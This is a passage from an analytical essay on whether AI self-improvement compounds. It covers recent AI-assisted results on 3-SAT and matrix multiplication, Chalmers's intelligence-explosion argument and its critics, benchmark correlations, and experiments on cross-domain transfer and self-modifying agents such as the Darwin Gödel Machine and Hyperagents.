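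The refutation did less damage to existing theory than many people expected. Researchers had used the hypothesis to prove that hundreds of other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results survive almost unchanged under a weaker assumption from 1990. For example, for a version of 3-SAT whose connections can be drawn on a page without crossing, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the weaker one still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. However, the weaker assumption is too weak to distinguish running times whose exponents differ by a factor of log n.

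The algorithm has no practical use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) worked with Claude models to calculate how large a problem must be before the method beats the best existing ones. In the most favourable case, counting solutions to a formula with as many conditions as variables, they lowered the threshold from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates a threshold of 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, and shows that no algorithm with the same grid structure can help below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The OpenAI algorithm has even higher thresholds. No computer could hold a problem large enough to benefit, so the discovery can't have made AI training cheaper.

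### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a better candidate, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in blocks using seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

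Progress since then has been very uneven. The exponent had fallen to about 2.376 by 1990, but it took until 2026 to reach 2.3712. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 28 times as large as that of the previous 36 years. A forecast based on the exponent's recent rate of progress would have been badly wrong.

OpenAI's proof did not construct the algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon did. The method recovers the results of c + 2 polynomial multiplications from only c of them, at the price of slightly longer polynomials, and repeats the trick in many variables until the savings add up. The exponent it can approach is:

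(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

At c = 10 this is about 2.367, already slightly better than the old record. It falls to 2.261 at c = 100 and 2.251 at c = 1,000, and approaches 2.25 as c grows.

In November, OpenAI's AI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can do better. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, outlines the argument. A lower exponent would allow impossibly small circuits for checking lists for repeated items. Many researchers had hoped to lower the exponent to 2, but the proof rules that out, so no AI system, however capable, would gain anything by continuing the search.

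Inverting a matrix and calculating its determinant have the same exponent as matrix multiplication, so their theoretical speed improved too. The November proof also contained a discovery that OpenAI had not announced. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed while reading the proof that its argument required a new lower bound on circuits. Under this bound, a circuit checking a list for repeats needs more than a constant number of logic gates per item as the list grows. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had recognised its importance before publication.

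None of this has made AI training cheaper. The number of operations an algorithm needs depends on a constant as well as a power of n. Pass describes the constants in the new algorithm as "enormous", and they outweigh the saving from its smaller exponent at any size that a computer can handle. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that saving is a factor of a thousand, since n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The lower bound is not an algorithm, so it offers no speedup. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* calls the result primarily theoretical and expects no sudden increase in the speed of AI tools. A later method with the same exponent and much smaller constants could make training cheaper, and the proof does not rule one out.

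Each of these two results led to several others within weeks, so counting them would raise the average multiplication factor for theoretical computer science. But the average that matters for AI self-improvement includes only gains that make the next AI system better or cheaper to build, and neither result has done that so far.

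## Whether general intelligence can play the part of capital

A faster way to multiply matrices helps only with work that multiplies matrices. General intelligence would help with almost everything, including the design of AI, so it is the most natural candidate for a universal resource other than money. Anyone who expects it to compound reliably, in AI research and beyond, has to accept three premises:

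- Design: some capability helps to design AI with more of that same capability.
- Proportionality: a gain in that capability brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design AI that has it.
- Correlation: other capabilities that people care about rise along with it.

A small saver's money easily meets the matching conditions, because it earns a fixed return and buys almost anything.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

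Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful version of Good's argument. Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so he restates the argument without that assumption, using two capacities called G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that any increase in it brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is any capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. In Good's argument, intelligence is both G and H, but G could be programming ability, for instance, and H some kind of reasoning.

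Chalmers writes G′ for the highest level of G that a system can give to a system it creates. Suppose people have a G of 1 and can build an AI with a G of 1.1. If G′ rises at least in proportion to G, that AI can build one with a G of at least 1.21, and after n generations:

G ≥ 1.1ⁿ

G passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. H can grow more slowly, because Chalmers requires only that H pass any given level once G is high enough, which he calls loose tracking. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, H passes 100 times the human level after 73 generations.

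He also weakens the requirements in two ways. They need to hold only within one type of AI design, as long as each system can build a successor of the same type. H may also rise in the systems the designers create, even if it doesn't rise in the designers. For example, skill at designing AI probably doesn't make a system happier, but it might help it create happy ones.

The conclusion is about what such systems could do. Disasters, shortages or a decision to stop could still keep them from doing it, and Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was either a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

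### Skill that helps to build more of the same skill

The design premise already has some support. AI systems write much of the code for their successors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and each generation has been better at programming than the last. So programming skill helps people build AI that programs better. Chalmers's argument requires more, because G′ measures what a system can create, and in 2026 people still choose the research questions and judge the results.

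A parody in Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) shows how little follows from the design premise alone. It posits a superteacher who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a form of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Yet teachers have trained other teachers for centuries without any explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. AI designers might avoid these diminishing returns because they can change the system that does the learning.

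Teaching satisfies the design premise but probably not the proportionality premise, so the argument depends mostly on proportionality. In 2012, Chalmers called this premise the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his original article had focused on it.

### How close to proportional the returns must be

The proportionality premise is that the elasticity of G′ with respect to G is at least 1. This elasticity already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a system is 10 per cent more capable than its predecessor and does 10 per cent more research. If, because the easy ideas are gone, it builds a successor only 8 per cent better than the one its predecessor could have built, the elasticity is about 0.8 and the premise is false.

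However, a large increase in G doesn't require an elasticity of 1. Suppose again that people can build an AI 10 per cent above their own level, and that the elasticity stays at some value e below 1. Each gain is then smaller than the one before, and G levels off at 1.1^(1/(1 − e)) times the human level.

| Elasticity | Gain in the second generation | Level at which G stops rising | Generations to reach 100 times the human level |
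|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.21 times human | never |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 2.6 times human | never |
| 0.98 | 9.8% | 117 times human | 168 |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | about 13,800 times human | 66 |
| 1 | 10% | no limit | 49 |

Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which gains of 10 per cent lead to gains of 5 and then 2.5 per cent, is close to the first row. At an elasticity of 0.99 the premise is still false, but G rises far beyond the human level. The second generation improves by 9.0 per cent at an elasticity of 0.9 and by 9.9 per cent at 0.99. Few tests of AI could detect that difference, yet the final levels differ by a factor of more than 5,000.

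The elasticity also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each system can build one with twice its own G, every gain is 100 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. He therefore restricts it to scales that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing people and animals, and may not apply to systems far more intelligent than either.

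His positive evidence for proportionality is brief. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was relatively close to an average person's, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), finds this evidence much too weak because it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These criticisms seem right, so Turing's case doesn't directly support the proportionality premise.

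Thorstad also thinks that rapid growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and so needs correspondingly strong evidence. A good fit to past growth is not enough. In 1960, researchers published a model of world population in which accelerating growth led to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

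Thorstad's main reason to expect slower growth is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased research spending enough to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

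Falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration, though. The Jones equation includes it, and growth still accelerates if AI adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth assume falling research productivity. Forethought estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, research productivity could keep falling while progress sped up. The disagreement is therefore about which effect is larger, and Thorstad's examples from medicine and farming can't show that for AI.

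Thorstad next objects that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If AI makes nine tenths of a task instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the task gets only ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power plants, and AI is unlikely to make all of them thousands of times faster at once. Chips also face physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

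These are good reasons to doubt that growth could continue forever, but they are weaker evidence about when it would slow. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. A tenfold speed-up would also be enormous by ordinary standards, even if no further speed-up followed.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

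Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* casts doubt on the chess and Go results. Strength in both games is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds grow tenfold per decade. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but does not support proportionality, since a defender of proportionality who prefers the odds must still explain why the odds measure the ability to design AI.

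*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson and a co-author, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the objections to the weak version are much less compelling, and that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. That may well be right, but it is a claim about danger, and a burst of progress could be dangerous without starting a steady cycle.

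A self-improvement loop might also make up for weak returns to intelligence with greater numbers or speed. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson's co-author argued that copies of one talented researcher could add more than the same number of new hires, because hires come from a limited pool of talent. A critic replied that a company staffed by copies of one person would share all of that person's blind spots. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years. It would be far beyond us even if it were no cleverer than they were. But greater numbers and speed add labour, and a loop that relies on them could stall at any problem that needs a better idea than the copies can produce.

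### What human evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky sees no sign in the record of human evolution that each equal step in intelligence took ten times as much natural selection as the one before. He infers from this that better minds did not become drastically harder to find, since natural selection has no foresight and worked in much the same way throughout.

He then asks what would happen if the improving mind supplied the effort itself. Let P be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and I its intelligence. Natural selection adds to P at a roughly constant rate. In a self-improving system, P grows at a rate that depends on I:

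dP/dt = I

Yudkowsky infers from the evolutionary record that I rose in proportion to P or slightly faster. If I equals P, growth is exponential. If I equals P^1.2, growth accelerates and becomes infinite at a finite date. If I equals only the square root of P, intelligence grows linearly. A fairly small error in interpreting the fossils could therefore change which kind of growth he predicts.

Brain size is a separate clue. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking had brought little benefit, evolution would have kept the energy saving and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better mental "software" made larger brains more worthwhile. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient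 lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky adds that human evolution did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the view that equal gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this evidence is hard to quantify. The pressure for intelligence probably increased over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Difficult births may have limited head size. And only planets where intelligence evolved have observers, so our own history may make the evolution of intelligence look too easy.

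Some of the human advantage may also have been a one-time gain. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's argument that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture. The ability to share culture plausibly has a threshold, so a small change in the brain that took a species past it could have had very large effects, while a second small change might do much less.

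Even on Yudkowsky's reading, evolution provides evidence only about how hard it is to find better minds. No early human designed the brain of the next generation, so evolution can't show whether better minds are better at finding still better ones. That part of the proportionality premise needs evidence from AI research.

### Hanson's theory of betterness

The correlation premise says that if AI systems become steadily better at designing AI, they or the systems they build will also become better at other things. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and considers it an open question how much other abilities improve when one does.

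Hanson argued against the idea in his 2011 blog post *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone who discovers a theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve themselves and then the theory, and soon has better businesses, better weapons and control of the world. The story is absurd because "better" just means whatever we want more of, and a better joke has little in common with a better bridge. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" was a similar word for many separate mental abilities. If so, there may be no powerful general theory of intelligence to discover.

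One reply is that brains are real mechanisms, and a single brain can handle many kinds of tasks. A mind is the only known device that improves both jokes and bridges. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that people can write computer programs with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows, and play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot predators. This shows that "intelligence" refers to something more unified than "betterness" does, but not that the mechanism has one part whose improvement would help in every domain.

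In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson argues that brains have no such part. He compares them to cities and ecosystems, where many useful details matter more than the overall design. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Hanson thinks this could be because many distinct modules contribute to each task.

Suppose a brain has 100 modules whose quality varies independently, and each task uses 50 of them at random. Two tasks then share 25 modules on average, and performance on them has a correlation of about 0.5 across people, although no module is general. Improving one module helps with half of all tasks, but only slightly. Broad progress would therefore require many separate improvements, and would look more like a steady accumulation of cascades than interest on capital.

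Hanson also points out that people are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors. Yudkowsky uses much the same fact to argue the opposite. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests to him that human minds are far from the best possible design. Both can be right, since a mind may have much room for improvement spread over thousands of separate skills.

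### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Thorstad summarises the definition as taking into account the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, and what the system already knows or has experienced. A program that reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games is more intelligent in this sense than one that needs ten million, provided both started with the same knowledge.

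On this definition, AI could improve on every existing test without becoming more intelligent, if developers supplied more data and computing power for each skill. Such gains would not act like capital, because the next skill would take as much data and computing power as the last. An improvement in learning efficiency would come much closer, since it would reduce the amount needed for many later skills.

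Chollet also argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain works with a body, an environment and a culture, so on his view improving the brain alone would soon bring little benefit. Chalmers had answered similar objections in 2012, arguing that if a body and a culture are essential, developers can give AI systems robot bodies and surround them with other intelligent systems. That would meet the objection in principle, but it would also slow the self-improvement loop. An AI company can copy a model in minutes, but laboratories, institutions and experience of the physical world take much longer to build up.

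### Scales that reach infinity

The correlation premise can fail even if some measure of AI capability grows without limit. Ord gives the example of an AI system that makes one mistake in every ten tasks, then one in 100, then one in 1,000, and eventually none. The average time between failures becomes infinite, but accuracy rises only from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord uses this case to show that a singularity on one scale may mean only that a system has mastered one kind of task.

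Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks tested. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Intelligence on an ordinary scale and its logarithm are similar, so switching between them can't create or remove a singularity. Time between failures and accuracy are not similar, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. Chalmers's loose tracking requires only that H grow without limit whenever G does. His argument therefore fails for any H that has a ceiling, or that stops responding to G at some point.

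Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, may be a G of this kind. With an unlimited supply, an AI system could solve many problems it cannot solve now. But much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs and computer code, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. A system with unlimited computing power could test billions of candidate proofs and keep the valid ones, but it would have no comparable way to tell which of billions of peace plans would work.

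### One general factor in benchmark scores

Test scores provide the most direct evidence of a general ability. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives a correlation of 0.72 between people's verbal and mathematical abilities, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of their left and right hands. The essay concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way as strength. It also notes that GPT-4 does better than GPT-3 on both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

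Statistical studies have found a similar pattern across many AI models. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. To calculate it, Epoch AI assumes that every model has a single level of capability and every benchmark its own difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the known scores. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), also found one dominant component, along with a weaker second one that combined strength at agent tasks with relative weakness at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

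These results are good evidence that a model with high scores on some benchmarks will also do well on others, but much weaker evidence that improving one skill improves another. Suppose a lab trains three models with increasing amounts of computing power and data on every subject. They score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 30, 45 and 60 in persuasion. The correlation is perfect, and one factor explains all the differences. The lab then gives the third model extra training in mathematics alone, which raises its mathematics score to 95 but leaves its persuasion score at 60. The general factor reflected how much computing power and data the lab used for each model across all subjects, so it could not predict the effect of extra training in one subject.

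Grip strength works much the same way. People with a strong right hand usually have a strong left one, because both depend on age, sex, build and general exercise. Someone who trained only the right hand would mostly strengthen that hand.

This matters because a self-improvement loop could change how models come to differ. Until now, developers have usually made new models larger and trained them on more of everything, which raises many scores together. A loop that concentrated on AI research would resemble the extra mathematics training, and the old correlations might no longer hold. Benchmarks also leave out most abilities that are hard to score, so a general factor calculated from them can't show whether those abilities improve too. Researchers have to train a model on one skill and measure another to find out whether the first improves the second.

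## Experiments on whether gains carry over between domains

In 2025, two research groups trained language models in one domain and tested them in others. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. This method had brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If those gains don't carry over to other domains, a self-improvement loop that relies on the method will mostly make models better at mathematics and programming.

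### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and two by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating written solutions, in this case correct ones from a larger model. The table gives average scores for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and for whichever of the other two did better at mathematics.

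| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

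The two copies ended up almost equally good at mathematics, but one improved at everyday tasks while the other's score on them fell by more than half. In programming, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. Whether learning mathematics helps a model in other domains therefore depends on the training method.

Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark. The score there rose from 10.7 to over 65 in every trained copy, which may mean that the original model often failed to answer in the required format. Excluding that benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, and imitation raised it by less than one point.

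The planning benchmark also distorts Huan and colleagues' transfer index, which divides the average percentage gain elsewhere by the average percentage gain in mathematics. By this measure, the weaker imitator transferred its skill to other reasoning about nine times as well as the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Its index was high because it had gained little in mathematics and because the planning score started low.

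The researchers also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. The training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation because it changes the model less. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so it mainly becomes more likely to write things it could already write. A model trained by imitation has to reproduce someone else's text. The researchers compared word choices before and after training and found that reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task.

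The researchers' measurements of the models' internal activity only partly support this explanation. On mathematics problems, the activity shifted less than half as far after reinforcement learning as after imitation. But on the everyday tasks, where the scores differed most, the two shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2 on the researchers' scale).

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

The other group, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), compared six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each model in all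 six.

Models improved in mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another domain. Their performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved little unless they trained on those domains directly. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from the models' original training data. It included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning helped the models use that knowledge. It included far fewer logic grids, so training in other domains had less relevant knowledge to bring out.

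Training in other domains readily improved results on school-level mathematics and simple programming exercises, but it helped much less on harder contest problems in the same subjects. A test suite of easy tasks would therefore overstate how well gains transfer.

The gains could be narrow, as scores on zebra puzzles show. In these puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored 81 and 87 per cent on a standard mathematics test, but 1 per cent or less on the puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 77 per cent in mathematics and 39 per cent on the puzzles.

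Training on harder problems in one domain sometimes lowered scores in another. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mostly on hard ones. The model trained mostly on hard problems scored higher on a mathematics contest (21.7 per cent against 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks (73.1 against 82.3). It scored 3 points lower on one of two table benchmarks and 3.5 points higher on the other. A self-improvement loop that kept selecting the hardest problems in its own domain could therefore make a model worse in other domains.

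Mixing the domains avoided most of this interference. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each domain did about as well in every domain as a model that specialised in it, and sometimes better. The mixed model trained on six times as many problems as each specialised model, so this isn't evidence that mixing is more efficient. But a developer who can write checkable problems for a domain can add that domain without losing much performance in the others.

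### New skill or better use of old knowledge

This kind of transfer may run out. If training in one domain only helps a model use what it has already learned about another, the gains end once the model is using all of that knowledge.

Researchers test whether training enables a model to solve new problems by giving it many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. On a mathematics contest, the smaller Guru model did better than the untrained model when each had a few attempts, but the untrained model caught up when each had 64. Training had made correct answers more frequent but had not enabled the model to solve many new problems. On Zebra puzzles, by contrast, both Guru models solved puzzles that the untrained models did not, which suggests that they had learned something new. The larger Guru model also stayed ahead in mathematics at every number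 of attempts tested, so the smaller model's result may not hold for larger models.

Cheng and colleagues also cite a finding that some models, especially those in the Qwen family, get better at mathematics even when the rewards during training are random or wrong. Both transfer studies used Qwen models. If such a model improves at mathematics after practising programming, the programming may have contributed little, because almost any training might have had a similar effect. A fair test needs a control group trained on random or wrong rewards, and it should include model families that don't improve with such rewards.

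In both studies, the clearest transfer was to domains the models already knew well. The models were small, and frontier models in 2026 have seen far more of most domains, so they might transfer skills more widely. If transfer depends on familiarity, though, they would still need direct practice in domains about which little has been written.

### A better agent or a better improver

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it that supplies instructions, tools and a workflow. Developers can let the agent rewrite this program without changing the model. This is much cheaper than training a new model, so researchers can run the self-improvement loop many times.

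Self-improvement can produce a better agent, which solves more tasks, or a better improver, which finds larger improvements. Suppose an improver takes an agent that solves 20 out of 100 tasks and raises it to 30, then to 40, then to 50. These gains don't compound, because each is the same size. If the improver had also improved, it could take the original agent from 20 to 35 in the same number of attempts it first needed to reach 30. Researchers can therefore test whether an improver has improved by giving the old and new versions the same starting agent and the same number of attempts.

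In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that used a language model to propose improvements to a piece of code and kept the best one. They then gave the program its own code to improve. With GPT-4, average performance on a pattern-finding task rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly, and the damaged program then did worse in the next round. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3 per cent.

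Zelikman and colleagues also tested an improved version of their improver, produced in a GPT-4 run, on five tasks that had not been used to improve it. It beat the original on all five, though by very different amounts. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on 3-SAT problems, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on a scheduling-like assignment problem. All five were algorithmic problems that the improver solved by writing code, so the test covered new tasks within one broad domain.

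### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that tests its changes instead. It starts with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent reads records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

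After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

To test whether it mattered which agent made the modifications, the researchers repeated the experiment with the original agent making all of them. Its descendants got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

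The changes carried over to other programming tasks, but unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the original.

The changes to the program surrounding the language model also helped when the researchers replaced the model, though the size of the gain varied widely. The improved program raised the SWE-bench score from 23 to 33 per cent with o3-mini and from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters for compounding because if improvements became useless with each new model, the process of improvement would have to start again from nothing.

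All of these tests were in programming, where an agent uses nearly the same skill to do its tasks and to improve itself, because both involve editing code. In most other domains the two skills differ. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, would not become any better at editing its own program.

### Taking an improver to a new domain

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to domains of this kind. One part of their system does the task, and another improves both that part and itself. They ran it on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

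After 100 rounds, accuracy on new papers had risen from 0 to 71 per cent. This exaggerates the improvement, because the original agent scored 0 only by failing to answer in the required form, and random guessing would be right half the time. On the robot task, which required a kind of movement the agents had not practised, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored 0 on both tasks, but a version the researchers had adapted by hand to each domain did nearly as well as the new system.

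The researchers then tested transfer to a third domain, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred the part that does the task, the improver, both or neither, and let the system produce new marking agents for 50 rounds while keeping the improver fixed. The table shows the typical gain in marking accuracy over five runs.

| Carried over from the earlier domains | Gain in accuracy | 95 per cent confidence interval |
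|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a better improver can be useful outside the domains where it developed. The task-solving part had learned to judge papers and write reward functions for robots, which was of little use for marking mathematics. But the improver had picked up habits that help with almost any project, such as keeping records of which changes worked and writing notes for later rounds. In one note, it recorded that an earlier version judged papers accurately but too harshly, another was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

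The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Here too, the starting agents scored 0 because they didn't answer in the required format. Without the transferred improver, the system usually failed to fix even this in 50 rounds. Some of the 0.62 therefore came from learning how to submit an answer, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

The results were less favourable in a longer comparison, in which the researchers let the improver keep changing itself for 200 rounds. Runs that began with the transferred agents reached an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. Transfer gave the system a head start, but the runs from scratch almost caught up. This resembles the windfall in the textbook model of capital, which raises output for a while but does not change the level it eventually reaches.

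If skill at improving compounded, we would expect the lead to widen. Zhang and colleagues argue that gains become harder at high scores, so a small lead could still be meaningful. That is possible, since a marking program designed by people scored only 0.67 on the same test. Starting from that program, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. But five runs for each method are too few to distinguish a small lasting advantage from none, and the researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

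Another approach is to select agents that are good at improving. *Hyperagents* and the Darwin Gödel Machine choose which agent to modify partly by its own score, but an agent that scores well may have disappointing descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This comes closer to measuring whether an agent leads to better agents, which compounding requires.

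### Whether every loop levels off

Published experiments contradict El Louadi's claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that every experiment designed to test sustained self-improvement has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then a plateau. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, the line of agents that led to the best one had a setback in round 56 but later surpassed every earlier agent. In a *Hyperagents* run, the agent's notes list generation 62's robot-walking score as the best up to that point. The Self-Taught Optimizer's average performance rose for three rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5.

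AlphaGo Zero is an older counterexample. It kept improving at Go by playing against itself, but its learning method stayed fixed, so it did not get better at designing Go programs.

El Louadi's main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose gains reportedly level off after two to four extra steps of reasoning. This is weak evidence about self-improvement, because a model that thinks longer about one question isn't producing a better successor. The experiments do support a narrower version of the claim. The gains didn't keep growing from round to round in any of them, and people always kept some essential part of the system fixed, such as the language model, the learning method or the test.
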